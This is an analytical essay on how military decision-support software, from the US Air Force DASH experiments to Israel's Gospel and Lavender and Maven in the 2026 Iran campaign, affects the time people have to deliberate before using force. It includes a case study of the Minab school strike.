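# Decision-support systems and the time to deliberate before using force

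## How decisions to use force are made and what the software does

Armed forces use software at almost every stage between noticing something and attacking it. Programs search drone video for vehicles and phone records for patterns, propose targets, draft plans and estimate what an enemy will do next. Such a program is a decision-support system if it only informs or recommends and a person formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on large datasets instead.

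People disagree about whether decision-support systems give their users more or less time to deliberate. Some argue that software that detects and identifies a threat sooner gives users longer to decide how to respond. Others argue that users end up with less time, because faster software means they have more decisions to make, their enemies act faster and their superiors become impatient. The effect depends on which parts of the process the software shortens and who gets to use the time saved.

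### The kill chain

US forces divide an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fullest public accounts are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all the US services, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021), which describes the same steps as carried out in an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. Other countries' forces divide the process somewhat differently.

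Many of the decisions come before the first step. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all services in an operation, sets the objectives and priorities, defines which targets count as urgent, and either approves the target list or delegates that approval. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the standing directives on when and how forces may fight.

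In the **find** step, analysts and sensor operators watch the places where they expect targets to appear, guided by the commander's priorities and an intelligence collection plan. When a detection deserves a closer look, the staff can pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching it, or discard it.

To **fix** the target, the staff use more sensors to identify it and determine exactly where it is. The commander of the air forces, or often staff in the operations centre, may decide to take a surveillance aircraft off other work to do this. The staff also estimate how long the target will remain open to attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call its "window of vulnerability". During the **track** step, operators keep the target in view and update that estimate. If they lose the target, they go back to fixing it, or even to finding it.

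The decision to attack falls in the **target** step. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, and take a recommendation to whoever holds the authority to engage. The joint force commander can delegate that authority to the air commander, who can delegate it again, for instance to the director of the operations centre. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander holds it. According to the U.S. Air Force, the target step can be the longest because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

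In the **engage** step, a crew receives the order and carries it out. Identification continues during the attack, so new information can still change the decision. In the **assess** step, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and had the intended effect, then decide whether to recommend another attack.

Real operations are less orderly, and staffs run steps in parallel to save time. An armed drone that spots a target with its own camera can complete the find and fix steps almost together, and the approval that follows is much shorter.

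### Planned targets, sudden targets and the decision for war

Deliberate targeting means attacking targets planned in advance. In an air campaign, these targets go into an air tasking order, the document that assigns missions for a set period, normally 24 hours. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing each order. About five orders are active at any one time, with one being assessed, one being carried out and three being prepared. Once the commander has approved the planned missions, the crews flying them normally have the authority to engage.

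Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or change, too late for that cycle. The U.S. Air Force stresses that the steps are the same in substance as in deliberate targeting and differ only in timing, but the whole process may have to fit into minutes. It also warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too. According to the Air Force, hurrying means less coordination, less thought about fuse settings and the direction of attack, and sometimes using a badly suited weapon because it is on the nearest aircraft. Commanders have to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of losing the target.

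Both kinds of targeting normally take place within a conflict that a government has already decided to fight. Political leaders make that decision, which is governed by a separate body of law. A state that claims self-defence has to show that force was necessary, proportionate and an immediate response to an attack. Within a war, the people planning strikes have other legal duties, above all to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians. Software can introduce errors into either decision. A bad target nomination can lead to the wrong people being killed in an existing war, and a war could start because of a false missile warning. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss the second danger as "putative" self-defence, in which a state believes in good faith, but wrongly, that it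 is under attack and responds with force.

### What the software takes in and puts out

Most people already use decision-support systems. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares military systems to navigation apps and the recommendation engines of online shops. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the systems' functions into describing, predicting and recommending, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses nearly the same division. One system can do all three. Four kinds of output matter most for the use of force.

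*Sensor fusion* combines many streams of data into a single picture. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, as taking in satellite, radar and acoustic data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models then detect and track objects, and language models search the text. Palantir says the system alerts users when conditions they have set are met.

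*Target nomination* software proposes particular people, buildings or vehicles to attack. It can use data such as phone locations, contacts and daily movements, which it compares with the habits of people the military already suspects. Israel's reported use of the resulting target lists in Gaza made this the best-known type.

*Plan generation* starts from an objective, the available forces and the situation on the ground, and produces one or more courses of action, the military's term for plan options presented to a commander. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut a process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

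*Attack prediction* uses past patterns and current signs to estimate how likely an enemy is to move or strike. Much less is publicly known about this use. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details about AI at the strategic level, which includes early warning and simulations of an adversary's response. Most reported systems worked closer to the battlefield.

Commercial products often combine these functions. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and planning software, which Palantir also builds.

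How much of the analysis a system combines into a single output affects how much time a person needs to deliberate. The ICRC contrasts a program that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that reports 85% confidence in an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. In the first case, a person still has to work out whose vehicle it is, whether it poses a threat and what to do about it, and can notice a mistake at each point. In the second, the output already includes much of that work, and the user may only have to decide whether to trust it. The method of computing also affects how long checking takes. A rule-based program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. With machine learning, it can be unclear why the system produced a given output, so checking takes longer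 or doesn't happen.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such weapons operate only in the execution phase of an attack, whereas decision-support systems are used throughout the targeting process. They also note that the two lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system kills no one unless a person believes it and acts on it. Some equipment can fall into either category depending on a setting. The US Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

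The person between the software's output and the use of force is therefore the only safeguard, and needs time to act as one. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support". The word implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which is what needs to be tested.

### The time budget

The *decision window* is the time between the first sign of a threat or target and the last moment at which acting still works. Several things use up that window. Somebody or something has to register the sign (detection) and work out what it is and what the options are (assessment). Information has to reach the person with authority, and the order has to travel back (communication). The weapon, or whatever else the order sets in motion, then needs time to take effect (execution). What remains is *deliberation time*, in which people can question the information and weigh alternatives:

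**deliberation time = decision window − detection − assessment − communication − execution**

In an invented example, a truck-mounted rocket launcher drives out of a shed and will drive back in after 30 minutes. The staff need 6 minutes to notice it and 10 to confirm what it is and check the surroundings. Messages take 4 minutes, and the missile takes 5 to arrive. That leaves the commander 30 − 6 − 10 − 4 − 5 = 5 minutes to consider whether the truck might be something else, or whether to wait until it is further from the nearby houses.

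Now add software that cuts detection to 2 minutes and assessment to 3. The commander has 16 minutes, more than three times as many. That is the case for faster machines, and as arithmetic it is sound. It holds only while everything else stays put, however:

| Case (all figures in minutes) | Window | Detection | Assessment | Communication | Execution | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 30 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
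| Software | 30 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Software, and the launcher's crew learns to leave after 18 minutes | 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Software, and headquarters now expects every strike within 15 minutes | 15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The software works as well in the last two rows as in the second, but the commander has less time than with no software.

A high volume of nominations has a similar effect, which the formula doesn't capture because it covers one target at a time. An officer's average deliberation time per case cannot exceed their working time divided by the number of cases. Suppose the software finds so many possible launchers that 20 nominations an hour reach the same officer. The officer then has an average of 3 minutes for each, even if each target alone would have allowed 16.

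Steps that run in parallel count only once in the time budget. When the deductions exceed the time available, nobody can deliberate in time, so people have to settle the matter beforehand through rules and delegated authority. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. This lets people think under less pressure, but without knowing the particular case. Some deliberation also takes place during "assessment". An analyst who spends ten minutes identifying a truck may well notice the family standing next to it. If a program identifies the truck in three minutes, the budget shows a gain of seven, but somebody has to use part of that time to look for what the analyst would have seen.

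Amoroso and colleagues' main objection to the hope of buying time with AI is that verifying its output may take as much time as it saved, or more. Their example is nuclear early warning. Even a very accurate detector can make a rare mistake, it can fail in ways no human observer would, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. With stakes this high, people have to verify what it reports. How long that takes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a missile warning and a report of a truck in a field.

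### Inherent and induced time scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues also separate two reasons why time runs short. *Inherent* time scarcity comes from the threat. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and the side under attack cannot lengthen that time by reorganising. *Induced* time scarcity comes from an organisation's own choice of pace or volume. Their example is the reported pressure on Israeli officers to review targets as fast as software produced them, although most buildings on such a list would still be there the next day.

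In the table, the launcher's crew imposes the 18-minute window and headquarters imposes the 15-minute one. A force can respond to inherent scarcity, as in the first case, by speeding up its sensors and communications or by becoming able to survive a first strike, so that it can wait. A commander can end induced scarcity, as in the second, by lowering the quota or adding reviewers. Faster software may make induced scarcity worse by making a higher quota look achievable. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

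Arms competition blurs the distinction between inherent and induced shortages of time. For a commander facing a faster opponent, the shortage is inherent because the threat determines how much time there is to decide. But each side hurries partly because the other does, so together they have induced a shortage that neither could end alone.

Whether the software leaves more or less time to deliberate therefore varies from one situation to another. A faster detection time is evidence about only one term of the formula. The effect also depends on whether the window moved, how many cases each person handles, and what pace superiors expect.

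Having ample time to deliberate does no good if people use it badly, which they can do in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer with automation bias may approve a target in seconds despite having fifteen minutes to decide, while one with algorithm aversion may use all fifteen minutes to convince himself that a correct warning is wrong.

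## Faster target lists and shorter human review

A targeting staff cannot finish cases faster than its slowest step allows. When analysts need weeks to find a target, the officer who approves targets has time to spare. Software that finds targets in minutes does not speed up the officer's review, so cases pile up and checking targets becomes the slowest step.

Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name in 2021 proposing a machine that would produce thousands of targets in the heat of a war. He wanted software to remove altogether what he called a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). Software can do most of the finding, but people are still needed to approve the targets.

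### The arithmetic of review

For a group of reviewers, the upper limit on the average time per case is:

**review time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items**

If analysts send 20 targets to one approving officer during a 12-hour shift, the officer has 36 minutes to review each. With 100 targets, the officer has 7.2 minutes for each, and with 1,000, 43 seconds. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, one officer can review 48 targets in a shift, and a force would need 21 officers to review 1,000. A force that has decision-support software but only one officer can either shorten the reviews or leave most of the targets unreviewed and not attack them.

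Real reviewers have less time than this, because they also eat, attend briefings and wait for people to call back. But they can spend more of their time on the difficult targets. Suppose 80 of the 100 targets are rocket pits in open fields that take two minutes each to review. That leaves 28 minutes for each of the other 20, which may be enough. But to divide the time this way, the officer has to know which 20 are difficult before looking at them closely.

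The formula applies separately to each group whose approval a strike needs. Hiring more analysts leaves the lawyers less time per target, because the analysts will send them more targets.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on how quickly software can help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It called the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the Air Force's claim that software made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

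DASH-2 was held in Las Vegas that summer. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a given target. The developers watched crews do the job without help and had two weeks to write their software. The organisers then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the series, told reporters that people had written three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

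Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of such a plan, which might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. In the Air Force's own, more favorable account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews, and that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true, since crews working by hand also make mistakes.

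The software produces the ten plans in eight seconds, but somebody still has to check them. If an experienced planner needed two minutes per plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the crews needed to write three by hand. The software saves time only if each check takes less than about a minute and a half.

That comparison slightly understates the software's advantage. Someone should also check the three handwritten plans, which would bring their total to 22 minutes. And a staff that needs only one workable plan can stop at the first of the ten that passes. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, this should take about three minutes on average, which is a large saving. But a staff that stops there gives up the wide choice of options that the Air Force presents as a main benefit. The three-minute estimate also assumes that the plans fail independently. If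 the tool failed to account for the clouds in one plan, it may well have done the same in all ten.

Two minutes per solution is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher. Claude described the mistakes as subtle, and a planner who hasn't seen the forecast will not notice that an infrared sensor is useless that day. In any case, the tools can produce too many solutions for a staff to check them all. According to Henley, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At two minutes each, one person would need more than 200 hours to check one company's output. In practice, a staff would have the software rank the solutions and would look only at the first few, so the ranking would largely determine which solutions they chose.

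### When the software's plans are better

The software did best in DASH-3, in September 2025. The Air Force brought in operators from Canada and the United Kingdom and set harder problems. Besides planning airstrikes, the participants had to reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged and protect a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

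If those figures held in real operations, they would weaken the case for treating human-written plans as the safe ones. A reviewer would find faults in more than half of the human-written plans and in about one in 33 of the best tool's plans. Most of the time spent checking that tool's plans would go to confirming good ones.

They might not carry over so neatly, for several reasons. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the series, explains that the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure.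 The company with the 97% score had cleaned up all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could read them.

Weather also played a smaller part than it would in a real operation, because the simulation could not fully include it and organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. This matters because Claude's example of a failure in DASH-2 was a weapon that didn't suit the weather. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

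Even so, producing a better plan in less than a minute is useful. An operator who starts with a usable draft can spend the remaining 18 minutes improving it or considering whether to attack at all. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a US participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the drafts as "80% solutions" and a good starting point. The published results don't include how long participants spent completing the drafts.

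### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Researchers have had no comparable access to the systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. Much of the public knowledge comes from unnamed soldiers and intelligence officers, and the IDF rejects the most serious claims. The fullest account of these systems is Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

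By that account, the IDF had for years kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations of enemy fighters and infrastructure. Analysts had to confirm each new entry with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, was meant to speed up the analysts' part. It combines the results of many algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. A former military leader said it could do a week's work in 30 minutes. Another system, Lavender, scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers, for example, can raise a person's score.

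The best-known figures for the change in output come from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, quotes him as saying that the IDF had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021. Over a full year, that would be 730 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the software's effect because it compares quiet years with an 11-day war in which everyone was working at full capacity. But even a tenfold rise would cut the review time per target to a tenth unless the IDF also had ten times as many reviewers.

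The number of targets attacked rose as well, though by much less. +972 Magazine collected totals for five campaigns in Gaza, from which the daily averages follow:

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

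In the earlier wars, the air force attacked targets faster than new ones could be found. Intelligence sources told the magazine that it had run out of targets with military value after about ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. The shortage unintentionally limited the bombing. That limit had gone by 2023, when a senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the IDF could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

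The software's share of the 2023 total is harder to determine. The IDF began with targets it had collected over years and, according to the Post investigation in the NZ Herald, turned to the Gospel for more when these ran low. In early November the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. "Helped" could mean that the software found the target or supplied one piece of information about a building the analysts already knew about.

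### The dispute over the 20 seconds

In April 2024, Abraham published the allegations that have shaped most of the later debate. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine the reasons for a recommendation or the raw intelligence behind it. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. According to Abraham, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

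At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 people on the list in just over 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there. Even a conscientious reviewer would have found hardly any of these errors with the reported check, because it tested only whether the target was a man, and a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass.

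In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests where analysts should look. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that appearing in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. It gives no figures for how long the reviews take.

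In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) finds the accounts easier to reconcile than they look. He argues that the IDF describes what it designed the tools for and how the process should work, while the officers describe how people used them after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 began the war. He also points out that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews. This is weak evidence for the figure, since armies leave many claims unanswered, but it does mean that the written rules cannot settle the matter.

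A later Post investigation, published in the NZ Herald, found that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded before a strike.

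The investigation is good evidence against treating 20 seconds as the standard review, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the reviews. Two people told the Post that, at the start of the war, the IDF reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male, which matches the account of Abraham's source.

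The two time estimates may also refer to different jobs. The Post's range covers analysts vetting recommendations, whereas Abraham's source described the final check before authorising a bombing. A target could have gone through both. The Post's range is too wide to give an average, since in a 12-hour shift an analyst could vet 240 recommendations at three minutes each or two at five hours each. Some reviews were probably extremely short and others thorough, but nobody outside the IDF knows the proportions.

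### Were there too few reviewers?

Because direct evidence is lacking, Elliott uses the number of available lawyers to judge whether targets could have been reviewed carefully. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, thought the command responsible for Gaza had at most about 50 lawyers available. Allowing for shifts, other duties and slow mobilisation, Elliott estimates that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. He finds it implausible that so few people could have reviewed targets carefully at that pace.

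The formula gives a less dramatic answer than one might expect:

**10 lawyers × 60 minutes ÷ 36 targets = about 17 minutes per target**

The input figures are uncertain. +972 Magazine cites the IDF spokesman's total of 2,687 targets for the first five days, which would allow 27 minutes to review each target. The historian Adam Raz calculated that the IDF was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, which would leave five minutes. Seventeen minutes might be enough for an isolated launch site that lawyers have already approved, but probably not for a block of flats where somebody has to find out who is at home.

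Cox, a former US military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of targets, objected to Elliott's argument in a reply to the article. He wrote that having a lawyer look at every file is good practice when there are enough lawyers, but that it isn't always possible in a large war, and that commanders with good legal training can decide many cases themselves. He also warned against basing an analysis on unnamed sources. Elliott answered that many of the first week's targets were probably not urgent, so the IDF could have slowed down.

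The size of the targeting staff supports Elliott on that point. The Post's sources said that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the early days of the war. If each worked 12 hours a day, they had 3,600 working hours a day, enough to spend an hour on each of the 37,000 people in Lavender in a little over ten days. They had other work, including the Gospel's suggestions, so it would have taken longer, perhaps several weeks. Still, a staff of that size did not have to review people in seconds or minutes. The pressure came largely from the pace the IDF had chosen, so this was mostly an induced shortage of time. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

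Reviewers short of time could not easily concentrate on the riskiest cases either. According to the Post investigation in the NZ Herald, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

### The case that faster staff work gives time back

Much of what a military staff does is clerical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found in *Beyond Targeting* that planners often need data which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets of their own design. People have to ask for the files, reconcile them and type the contents into another system. Copying fuel figures requires no judgement, so software can do it faster without shortening deliberation.

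Saving time early in the process can also give people better information when they decide. The staff who prepare an air tasking order must commit about three days ahead, based on what they know then. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision-support systems could shorten that lead time considerably while preserving quality and human judgement. If planners need only 24 hours, they can wait two more days before committing, and in that time they may learn that a family has returned to a house or that a source lied.

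Decision-support software can also make targeting more accurate. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the think tank RUSI, explains in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that software can bring together more evidence about a target than any analyst could read. A force that sets a high threshold for acting on the results, and confirms them from other sources, should make fewer mistakes. It could also test more combinations of weapon and timing to find the one that harms the fewest civilians, or call off the strike if none is acceptable. The IDF similarly says its own tools let people concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. Sylvia concludes, however, that the IDF used them to expand and speed up its targeting.

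Software can free time in all these ways. A commander can then use that time to deliberate longer or to consider more targets, or can reduce the staff instead.

### What forces did with the time

The most widely quoted American figure describes a reduction in staff. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that commands several divisions, began experimenting with the Maven Smart System in 2020. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 of its people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled 100 targets in a 12-hour shift, the staff time available for each target fell from 240 working hours to 2.4.

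Using 20 people instead of 2,000 may not have weakened judgement. If the other 1,980 only passed on messages and retyped coordinates, the remaining 20 can think for as long as their predecessors did. But some of the 1,980 presumably looked at pictures of the target, and one might have noticed something odd about it. The headcount shows that the corps matched an earlier output with a hundredth of the staff, but it doesn't show which kind of work was removed or how long anyone spent deciding.

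In Gaza, the available evidence suggests that most of the time saved was used to carry out more strikes. The daily average number of strikes in the first five weeks was about three times that of 2021. Supporters of this use of the technology see nothing wrong with that. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF briefed on its systems in 2021, told the Post that finding and destroying enemy capabilities sooner makes a war shorter and less deadly. His argument is for a faster pace of strikes, and it doesn't support the claim that reviewers had longer to think.

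Some evidence also suggests that software replaced better but slower checks. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby mast and compared the count with the district's usual population. A building got a green light if the estimate was 25% or less of its usual occupancy, and the file could then go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. The soldier thought that without the software the army might have phoned residents to ask whether they were at home, which would have taken much longer but been more accurate.

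The way armed forces measure success makes such choices more likely. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, wants doctrine to specify when a person must step in, and he expects AI to reduce the mental load on staff. He also calls time the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting. By that measure, a staff that saves ten minutes and uses them to reconsider a strike has gained nothing. Officials also tend to praise the tools for their speed. In March 2026, during the campaign against Iran, the US admiral Brad Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions, and that AI could reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds.

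To find out how the time was used, one would need to know when each recommendation reached a reviewer, when the reviewer decided, and how many other cases were waiting. The Air Force may have some of this data for the DASH experiments, because its researchers recorded the operators' workload as well as their performance. It has announced only the speed, number and quality of the plans. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, said that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare", but these figures neither confirm nor refute that expectation.

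The share of recommendations that reviewers reject would be just as useful. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers can recognise the errors, they should reject roughly one recommendation in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that they were approving most of the errors, whether each review took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Mimran has said that Israeli lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back, but the IDF does not say how often in its public account of its procedures.

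## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American campaign against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reporters have since reconstructed much of what US databases contained about the building, going back more than ten years. An outsider can therefore follow this target from its first file to the strike and ask at each step whether the people involved lacked time, and if so, why. Accounts of the targeting in Gaza seldom allow this, since they mostly give totals, procedures and soldiers' recollections.

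### What Maven did in Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel began the war together, and the American part was called Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk about this by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Stanley said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. For each target, it identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. He said commanders would otherwise have had to consult eight or nine systems.

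Most of this work comes after somebody has decided that a building is a military target, so doing it faster doesn't necessarily mean less thought goes into that decision. But Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, according to Albergotti's 2026 Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Users plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, and Albergotti writes that hours or days of work now take minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made an even stronger claim about AI's speed that March.

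Maven also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Accounts differ on how far Claude helped to choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both descriptions could fit the same output, depending on whether an officer treats a point of interest as a lead to research for a day before nominating it, or forwards it after a glance and so in practice lets the software choose the target.

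The figure of 1,000 is also the best available guide to the pace of the first 24 hours, but it is a count of suggested targets, and US forces may have struck more or fewer. They hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. By about 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The American total averages roughly 460 targets a day, slightly more than Israel's average in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza.

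### An entry that nobody corrected

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as a single compound. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN, March 2026) found that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) infers that the compound entered the US target database well over ten years ago. Classifying it as a naval facility may have been reasonable at the time.

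The classification remained in place after it was no longer accurate. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The problem of outdated target data is much older than Maven. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

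One analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. But the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

The New York Times also reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence and separate entrance had become visible, and the staff may have had a picture that already showed the school standing apart from the base. But a fence doesn't identify a school, and a reviewer without older imagery for comparison could not see that anything had changed. Newer pictures would have been clearer. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, a satellite photographed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently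 playing. Albergotti, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

### The last checks before the strike

The compound was almost certainly a deliberate target. According to Albergotti's sources, it would have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and Central Command maintained. Military lawyers scrutinise that list and would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school. Human reviewers normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

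The platform on which staff developed targets also contained alerts about old intelligence, The New Arab reports. Common Dreams, a progressive news site summarising CNN's reporting, says the alerts were messages to senior officers that the information "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the targets. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

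Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional step under US doctrine that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

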